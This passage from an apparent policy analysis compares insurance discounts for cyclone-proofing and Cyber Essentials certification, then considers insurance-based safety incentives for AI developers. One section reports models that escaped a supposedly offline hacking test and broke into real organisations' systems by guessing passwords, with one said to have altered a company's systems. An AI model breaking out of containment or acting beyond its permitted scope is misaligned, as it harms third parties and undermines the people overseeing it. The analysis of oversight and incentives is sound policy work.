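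If the premium matched the expected damage, a discount this small would be correct. Spending A$11,360 on shutters to prevent A$232 a year of insured damage is a poor investment, unless the shutters also have benefits the insurance doesn't cover, such as keeping the family safer. But the pool is meant to make insurance more affordable in cyclone-prone areas. If it charges homes there less than their expected damage, a 10% discount is worth less than 10% of that damage. A public reinsurer that lowers premiums to help people in danger therefore also reduces any discount it calculates as a percentage of those premiums.

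The regulator, the ACCC, also concluded in its final report that premium reductions alone were unlikely to motivate significant investment in protecting homes. In its survey, more than half of consumers rated the measures as barely affordable or unaffordable. Of those who had received a premium reduction, 62% said it made only a small difference.

The total value of the discounts is growing, though. It rose 29%, from A$7.3 million a year in March 2025 (ARPC, *Cyclone Reinsurance Pool Statistics Report March 2025*, 2025) to A$9.4 million in March 2026, while home premiums in the pool grew by only about 3%. Some owners may have strengthened their houses, but insurers may also have started asking about work that owners did years ago. The discounts are still only about 1.6% of what the pool charges for homes.

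### Whether insurers pass the discount on

Libatique reports that insurers' own estimates of the average cut in a customer's premium for recognised measures ranged from 0.9% to 16.7%, and most were below 6%. ARPC's discounts on cyclone reinsurance are larger, at 8% to 30%, but insurers may not be keeping most of the savings. A home insurance premium also covers fire, theft and the insurer's costs, so the reinsurance discount is a smaller percentage of the whole premium.

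In northern Western Australia, for example, the average home and contents premium was close to A$5,000 in 2024–25. Shutters could save at most A$232 on an average Pilbara home, under 5% of that premium, even if the insurer passes on the full saving. A new roof could save about 14%.

ARPC (2026) reports the regulator's finding that insurers are passing on the savings the pool has brought them. That finding concerns reinsurance costs in general, which an insurer can pass on by lowering its prices across a whole region. To reward the owner of one strengthened house, the insurer needs to know about the work and have a rule for how it affects the premium. ACCC's *Insurance monitoring report 2026* (2026) found that the pool had led more insurers to recognise such measures, but that some still had no system for doing so. Customers of those insurers could strengthen their homes without getting a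 lower premium.

In March 2025, the Australian Parliament's *Final Report on the Cyclone Reinsurance Pool* recommended funding the regulator to examine how far insurers cut premiums for protective measures, and to continue its monitoring until at least 2030. According to Insurance News, the government's response mostly just "notes" the recommendations. The regulator's monitoring role ended with its June 2026 report.

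### Grants compared with discounts

Queensland also gives some homeowners grants for the same kinds of work. The maximum grant is A$11,250 according to ARPC and A$15,000 according to Libatique. A grant for half the cost of shutters would give an owner A$5,680 at once, an amount the largest possible Pilbara discount would take 24 years to save. A grant also helps owners who can't raise the money for the work, unlike a discount spread over decades.

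ARPC credits the grants with raising uptake in Queensland, and its regional figures partly support this. Average premiums are higher in both zones of northern Western Australia than in any zone of Queensland. If discounts were leading owners to strengthen their houses, northern Western Australia should have more strengthened houses than Queensland.

| Homes with the measure on record | Far North Queensland | Northern Western Australia |
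|---|---|---|
| Stronger roller door | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Window protection | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Roof tied down | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| New roof | 6.0% | 1.4% |

Queensland is well ahead on roofs and roller doors but not on windows. Only window protection earns a discount on a house of any age, so Queensland's lead on the other measures may partly reflect a larger stock of old houses. Insurers in the two regions may also differ in how carefully they record the work. The figures are consistent with grants doing more than discounts, but establishing that would require comparing houses of the same age.

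### Testing the cyclone discounts against claims

ARPC had received 129,556 cyclone claims by March 2026, so it has far more evidence than Pool Re. Two houses on the same street face much the same wind in a cyclone, and putting shutters on one does not make the other more likely to be hit. By comparing similar houses after a large storm, ARPC could check whether tied-down roofs cut wind damage by about 20%.

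Low uptake would make this harder, despite the number of claims. If claims were spread evenly, only about 1,200 would come from homes with tied-down roofs, and many of those would be for flooding, which a stronger roof can't prevent. Some houses in the "unprotected" group would also have strong roofs that weren't recorded, which would make the comparison less reliable.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

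Cyber Essentials, a certificate the UK government introduced in 2014, has the most striking claims figure of the three schemes. It requires an organisation to have basic defences against common online attacks, such as firewalls, up-to-date software and control over who can use which accounts. These requirements overlap with some of VSAT's IT questions. The basic certificate rests on a self-assessment in five areas, which is "verified", unlike VSAT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*.

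Firms with a turnover below £20 million get £25,000 of free cyber insurance with Cyber Essentials certification, according to *How Cyber Essentials can lower your cyber insurance premiums* (2026), a blog post by the IT company Knowall. Knowall adds that insurers increasingly charge certified firms less for other cyber policies. Insurers decide this themselves, and the scheme sets no fixed percentage discount.

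In 2024 the cybersecurity minister announced that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without a certificate. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the figure to data from the provider of the free insurance. The UK government has since described the figure as "proving it works" and dated it to "last year", although the minister had already used it in 2024, so either the gap barely changed or the government reused an old figure.

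It is unclear who the uncertified organisations were. The free policy comes with the certificate, so they must have got their insurance some other way. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier, more specific figure from NCSC's 2023 review, which found 80% fewer claims among certified organisations than among others with the same insurance policy. Differences in what the policy covered therefore can't explain the gap, but differences between the organisations could.

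Those differences could produce a gap of 80% even if the certificate did nothing. Suppose that, with or without a certificate, a careful firm has a 1% chance of making a claim in a year and a careless firm has a 10% chance. Careful firms find the certificate easy to get, so they make up 90% of certified firms but only 5% of the rest. The claim rate is then 1.9% among certified firms and 9.55% among the others, which means certified firms make 80% fewer claims.

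A firm can also be attacked without making a claim. A small firm that received its cover automatically may forget about it, or may decide that a minor incident isn't worth the paperwork. A firm that chose and paid for a policy is more likely to claim on it.

The certificate probably accounts for some of the gap, though the published figures don't show how much. Installing updates closes weaknesses that criminals are known to exploit, so a firm that starts installing them in order to pass should be safer.

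Insurers can largely ignore this problem, since a safe customer costs them less whether or not the certificate made it safe. It matters to the government, which wants more organisations to get certified in the hope that they will suffer fewer attacks. If the certificate mostly identifies firms that are already careful, certifying careless ones may achieve much less than a 92% reduction.

One way to find out is to offer free certification and technical help to a random half of a group of uncertified firms, insure all of them on the same terms and compare their claims after two years. Another is to study suppliers whose customers required them to get certified, since those firms did not volunteer. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister said that organisations which require certification from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. But a customer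 that requires certification probably also chooses and supervises its suppliers more carefully, which could also reduce incidents.

The government published an independent evaluation in 2024. In its survey, 80% of respondents agreed that certification could reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, according to CyberSmart. This shows that most respondents thought certification was useful, but not how many attacks it stopped.

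The reward has not attracted many organisations. The Record reported that just over 31,000 held a certificate at the end of February 2024, under 1% of the more than 5 million that were eligible. That was up from 27,027 in the year to May 2023, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*. Many of the eligible organisations are probably one-person businesses with little reason to apply.

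### The three schemes compared

| | Community Rating System | Australian cyclone pool | Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of reward | 5% to 45% off the flood premium | 8% to 30% off the wind part of the reinsurance premium for a home | Free cover for smaller firms; other insurers decide their own discounts |
| Verification | ISO visits, and the town recertifies every year | The insurer reports the measure to ARPC | Verified self-assessment at the basic level |
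| Pass-through | The discount applies directly to the policy | The insurer decides; most estimate an average cut of under 6% for the customer | The firm gets the free cover directly |
| Effect on behaviour | Some towns have moved up, but the discount may not be the reason | ACCC thinks premium cuts alone are unlikely to prompt much investment | Under 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate in early 2024 |
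| Effect on losses | Points measure a town's work, not its claims | Research on each measure supports the rates; ARPC's claims could test them | 92% fewer claims, but careful firms may be likelier to get certified |

The flood scheme has the largest discounts and the most thorough checks. The checks are affordable because one visit to Kissimmee covers every eligible flood policy in the city. Sending an inspector to confirm the shutters on a single house in Cairns would probably cost more than the A$53 a year at stake. Shutters and roofs stay in place, so one reliable record can support a discount for years. Cyber defences and staff training can lapse within weeks, so checks on them have to be frequent as well as cheap.

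## Whether similar discounts could reward safety practices at AI developers

No government appears to reinsure losses caused by AI systems. The closest equivalent is Pool Re's proposal for two state-backed reinsurance programmes covering cyberattacks. Insurance Insider's *Market initially divided over Pool Re parametric state-backed cyber proposal* reports that insurers disagreed about how useful these would be. Such a programme might pay for some of the damage if an AI system hacked a company, but it is meant to get more British losses covered, not to make AI developers more careful.

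### What private insurers cover

Most business policies used to say nothing about AI, and so covered the harm it caused by default. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision) was covered this way, without being priced. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and help to sell new policies.

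Insurers are now excluding AI from those policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office issued standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes two versions, one of which removes cover for bodily injury as well as for claims such as defamation. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers are withdrawing from AI before any loss on the scale of the two bombings that led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism.

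A few insurers sell small amounts of specialist cover. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports a limit of 15 million euros or dollars for defined failures of an AI product. Munich Re separately offers up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The largest developers want billions in cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares, it warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

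### Cover priced on tests

AIUC comes closest to rewarding safety practices. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard of more than 50 requirements for AI agents, and insurers offer cover to companies that pass. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance matters because it "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk".

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for jobs such as customer support, was the first company to get a policy this way. Its agents went through 5,835 tests, many modelled on real failures, in 14 categories of risk. ElevenLabs did not announce what it paid, how much cover it got or whether a better result would have made the policy cheaper.

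Trout and colleagues explain how insurers could use test results to set premiums. Their formula multiplies the cost of a typical failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system, adjusts for the type of system and industry, and adds a margin. Suppose an agent handles 10 million tasks a year, fails once in 100,000 tasks, and costs its owner $20,000 each time. It will fail 100 times a year, costing $2 million. If the insurer keeps 20% of the premium as profit and makes no other adjustments, the premium is $2.5 million. An agent that failed half as often would cost $1.25 million to insure.

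Pool Re had no such method for VSAT, but the method works best for frequent, modest losses. Nobody can run thousands of realistic trials of an AI system helping terrorists make a biological weapon and count how often people die.

AIUC-1 also has no requirements for the developers of the underlying models, so a certificate for a customer-service agent gives no direct evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic trained the agent's model.

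### Trout's public scheme

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), the most detailed proposal for public cover, predates AIUC-1. It suggests that the government insure developers directly against disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms, would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run.

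A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. To estimate how likely they are, it would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if respondents expect 10% of the group to put the risk at 1 in 1,000, and 20% do, those 20% get a reward. In theory, respondents who expect a large enough majority of the others to be honest can expect to earn the most by being honest too.

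Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee, so that it gains nothing by lying about itself. Developers could agree to lie for one another, so he would also fine collusion heavily.

If the survey puts the chance that a training run leads to a $200 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $200 million, and the developer pays that amount as a fee. If it could convince the experts that its safeguards halve the risk, it would save $100 million. The aim is for developers to invest in safety whenever doing so costs less than the harm it prevents.

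The survey, as Trout describes it, probably would not reward safety practices. His sample question is how likely a disaster is for "an AI trained on compute *x*", with no mention of who trains it or how carefully. If the fee depended only on the answer, two developers using the same computing power would pay the same, like the owners of the two offices in Zone A, one with bollards and one without. Trout makes a similar criticism of fees under the US nuclear scheme, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its operator no reason to run it more safely. He does refer to individual fees for developers, but to reward safety practices, the survey would need separate questions about each developer's safeguards.

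Trout proposes one small discount, for developers that took part in the last several surveys. It would reward them for sharing information rather than for being careful.

The fees would help pay for safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula could help fund work that benefits the whole industry but that no single developer has enough reason to fund.

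### The nuclear precedent

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), a companion paper on losses that private insurers can still bear, proposes making only developers liable for catastrophic AI accidents, up to a cap and whether or not they were at fault. Developers would have to insure against this liability. Trout expects the insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and press for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers do.

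His strongest example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators must join to belong to their mutual insurer. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute applied pressure by sharing them with the company's board and the government regulator, not through a premium discount. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard created by the cover. For AI, he recommends making cover compulsory only for catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer owned by a few large developers.

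The two 2024 papers draw on US schemes for terrorism and nuclear accidents, and neither mentions Pool Re. Trout and colleagues also take their lesson about terrorism from the United States, where insurers withdrew cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Applying Pool Re's experience to AI developers, as the next few sections do, is therefore an inference from one field to another.

### A few developers instead of thousands of buildings

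Pool Re's members insure a very large number of businesses, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so inspecting AI developers would be much more affordable. VSAT's discounts were often worth less than a site visit would have cost. If five developers each paid an annual premium of $50 million, an insurer could spend $2 million a year inspecting each of them and use only 4% of its premium income.

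With so few customers, the state could also insure developers directly. Trout prefers this to reinsurance because it removes the insurers in between, who might not pass the full discount on to developers.

Five developers will never produce enough claims to show which safety practices work. If one of them stayed out, the pool could also lose a fifth of its premium. Pool Re requires member insurers to pass on all their terrorism business, but a similar rule wouldn't prevent this loss, because the developer itself could refuse to buy cover. That risk is one reason to make cover compulsory.

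A public reinsurer could instead copy Pool Re more closely and cover thousands of businesses that use AI. A bank could earn a discount by limiting what its AI agents may do without approval. But the model's developer would get no discount and might not know about the bank's. The scheme could influence the developer only if enough customers switched to models that were cheaper to insure.

### Harm to other people

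An office owner who fits stronger glass protects their own property, but the worst AI accidents would mostly hurt people who have no contract with the developer. The developer's insurance would therefore cover that harm only if the law made the developer liable for it. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes US liability for developing the most advanced AI as unresolved.

Even clear liability has limits, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a safety programme would halve that chance. The programme would save the public an average of $50 million a year. If the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer saves an average of only $500,000 a year. A 50% discount might therefore be fair to the insurer but give the developer only 1% of what the programme saves the public.

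The gap between insured losses and total harm could be even wider for AI than it was for Pool Re with attacks on crowds. A public reinsurer would need to cover a large share of the harm before fair discounts could reflect the public benefit of safety.

According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), insuring a risk usually requires a limit on the largest possible loss. Trout would cap liability, and doubts that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful. But neither the developer nor its insurer would save anything by preventing harm beyond the cap.

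### Good practice that keeps changing

Pool Re could base its questionnaire on police advice that had been settled for years. AI developers have at least four published frameworks to choose from, which differ considerably. Trout and colleagues compare how the frameworks treat hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. AIUC-1 requires particular safeguards and a pass in outside tests. The US government's framework recommends safeguards but requires none. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has only a general rule on checking outputs. The international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucination.

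These frameworks mostly concern businesses that build or use AI products. A reinsurer of developers would need to know, for example, whether a developer can keep a model contained during testing, prevent its theft and stop training when a test finds something dangerous. The reinsurer could require such measures without knowing exactly how much each reduces losses, much as Pool Re did, but it would then have to set the discount by judgement.

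The measures would also go out of date quickly. Pool Re's certificate lasted three years. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles about every four months. If that continued for three years, the tasks would become about 500 times longer. A safeguard that worked when the developer earned its certificate might be useless by the time the certificate expired. AIUC updates its standard and retests certified agents every quarter, which seems a more sensible interval.

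### Checking the answers

An AI developer's safeguards are in some ways easier to check than a business's answers to VSAT, because an outsider can attack a model thousands of times and record how often the safeguards fail. The reinsurer could also inspect the records of earlier tests. But how much these checks reveal depends on how much access the developer allows, and Trout and colleagues suggest rewarding deeper access with meaningfully lower premiums.

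Outside testing doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the company seeking a certificate decides which agent to submit and chooses its own auditor. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. He compares this arrangement to companies paying the agencies that rated their credit before the 2008 financial crisis.

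AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That defence is reasonable while AIUC bears those losses, but it would be much weaker if taxpayers covered most of them through a public reinsurer while AIUC collected fees for certificates. Pool Re's members were in a similar position when they accepted VSAT certificates. A public scheme would probably have to choose and pay the testers itself.

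### One contractor, four developers

In 2026 a mistake by one testing company, Irregular, led to break-ins by models from four developers. Irregular ran exercises in which models had to hack imaginary targets. It told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but it had left a connection open.

Anthropic disclosed the problem on 30 July. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, mostly with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. OpenAI followed a few days later. In one of its tests an imaginary target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one. (OpenAI's better-known incident, in which its models broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, was separate.)

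Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) mentions a report that the model altered the unnamed company's internal systems. Google was the last to disclose, in September. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, using guessed and publicly listed passwords, and stopped each time.

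According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, all these disclosures stem from one fault in one test scenario, which the company had fixed before Anthropic's announcement. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that four seemingly separate failures were largely a problem of managing one supplier.

These reports don't include an estimate of the financial damage, which may have been small. The amount matters less to an insurer than whether one mistake can hit several developers at once. Suppose each of four developers has a 5% chance a year of losing $100 million through a contractor's mistake. The expected total loss is $20 million a year whether or not they share a contractor. But the chance that all four suffer a loss in the same year is 1 in 160,000 if they use separate contractors whose mistakes are independent, and 1 in 20 if they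 share one whose mistake hits them all. With a shared contractor, the insurer must be ready to pay $400 million.

A discount could make this worse. All four developers were having an outside specialist test their models, which is the sort of practice a safety discount would reward. If the discount required a test by an approved company and only one or two companies were good enough, every developer would depend on them. These tests also caused the break-ins, so a reinsurer that required more testing would also have to check how the testers contained the models.

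A shared insurer could do this well, because one inspection of Irregular might have protected all four developers, and the insurer could have required all of them to make the fix at the same time. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, a single insurer that covers both airlines has the same advantage.

AI developers' customers are also exposed to the same failures. Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply the models for over 80% of business use, so a defect in one model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by AI Central, thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but was far more worried about a failure that hit many companies at once. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could build up across different kinds of insurance policy.

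To limit this danger, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start in the underlying model. This is sensible for a private insurer, but it leaves out the losses that a developer's own safety work could prevent, so customers' premiums would give the developer little reason to improve safety. A public reinsurer would have to cover those losses to create that incentive.

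### How large the discount would have to be

A discount *d* on an annual premium *P* saves a developer *dP* a year. Suppose a safety programme costs *C* a year and brings the developer other benefits worth *B*, such as fewer outages or more trust from customers. The discount changes the developer's decision about whether to adopt the programme only if *dP* is larger than *C* − *B*.

These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A year's insurance costs 5% of the maximum the policy pays. A safety programme costs $10 million a year, roughly the cost of 25 specialists at $400,000 each. Delaying a major release by a month costs $200 million in lost profit. Other benefits are zero.

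A developer with a $50 million policy, the largest that Munich Re offers, would pay a premium of $2.5 million. Pool Re's highest discount for security, 10%, would save it $250,000, enough to pay for about nine days of the safety programme or less than an hour of the delay. Even if the insurance were free, the developer would save only a quarter of the programme's cost.

The table gives the premium at which the discount alone would pay for each choice, and the amount of cover that premium would buy.

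| Discount | To pay for the $10 million programme | To pay for the one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million premium, $2 billion of cover | $2 billion premium, $40 billion of cover |
| 25% | $40 million premium, $800 million of cover | $800 million premium, $16 billion of cover |
| 40% | $25 million premium, $500 million of cover | $500 million premium, $10 billion of cover |

The larger discounts have precedents. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security, and that premiums for nuclear plants have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. But a 40% discount is hard to justify unless the safety measure it rewards is extremely effective. If expected claims make up half of the premium, the measure would have to cut them by 80%.

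So a discount could plausibly pay for a safety programme if developers bought at least ten times as much cover as Munich Re now offers. To pay for a month's delay, they would need at least 200 times as much. A discount that lasted several years would help, since the developer loses the month's profit only once, but a certificate valid for that long would be a poor guide to the safety of a model the developer kept changing.

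As with Pool Re's credit, a small discount can still change a close decision. If the programme brought the developer $9 million of other benefits, these would fall only $1 million short of its cost. A 2% discount on a $50 million premium for $1 billion of cover would make up the difference.

A compulsory fee like Trout's could have a much larger effect. In the earlier example, halving the risk saved $100 million, enough to pay for the safety programme ten times over or for about two weeks' delay. But the saving depends on the experts' guess at the risk. If they put the original risk at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $2 million, and halving the risk would save $1 million.

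### Whether it would be worth trying

Even a discount too small to pay for safety work might persuade a developer to accept an outside assessment. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test an AI system before covering it, which amounts to an audit. It also reports that a policy can reassure investors and regulators even when it covers only a fraction of the possible loss. A developer about to sell shares might value that reassurance more than the saving on its premium.

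Assessments would also produce data. If developers had to report accidents and near misses in a standard form, the reinsurer could learn which safeguards had failed and tell other developers.

Discounts can also reflect degrees of safety. Trout and colleagues point to an American schedule that scores towns' fire protection from 0 to 105.5 points. Insurers use these scores to set property premiums. A developer scored this way would benefit from each improvement, unlike a business that narrowly missed VSAT's pass mark.

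Developers might try to earn the discount without improving safety. They could write excellent policies and ignore them, or prepare a model for the known tests. Trout (2025) notes that critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers encouraging box-ticking and even helping customers hide information that could be used in court. A discount based on unannounced tests would be harder to earn dishonestly than one based on documents, though a developer might still pass the tests and then weaken its safeguards.

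A certificate might also reassure people too much. Zeltser warns that a certificate for a vaguely described agent may not apply to the one the customer uses. The problem would be worse under a government scheme, because the public might take a 10% discount as official confirmation that a model is safe, when it means only that expected claims are somewhat lower.

Public cover has drawbacks even if the discount works. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the objections that the state could end up paying for accidents while developers kept the profits, and that countries might compete to regulate AI less strictly. A discount would also improve safety only if it more than offset the moral hazard that the cover created.

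The US nuclear scheme limits this problem by making industry pay before the government does. Trout and colleagues describe three layers: about $500 million from private insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear companies collectively, and government cover above that. If AI developers similarly had to pay for one another's accidents, each would have a strong reason to want the others inspected, but they might also be tempted to keep quiet about a problem they all shared.

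The most promising version would combine compulsory cover with minimum requirements, and offer discounts only for going further. To get cover, a developer would have to contain its models during tests, report serious incidents and accept outside inspection. A developer that failed to do so could not release its model, which is a stronger penalty than losing a few per cent off its premium. The discount could reward harder measures, such as safeguards that can withstand a skilled attacker for weeks.

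Electrical safety provides a precedent for minimum requirements. US insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark gradually became a condition of getting insurance. Building codes later required certified products. But the requirements for AI models would need constant revision, whereas a mark for a sprinkler stays meaningful for years.

This version relies mostly on compulsion. If a regulator could already stop an unsafe release, the insurer's minimum requirements would add little, much as a discount adds little to what Martyn's Law requires of a theatre. If the largest developers owned the insurer as a mutual, they might set requirements that new competitors couldn't afford to meet, so a government that backed the mutual would need a say over the requirements and the prices. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government also share summary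 scores from classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, which would give the mutual evidence that no private insurer has.
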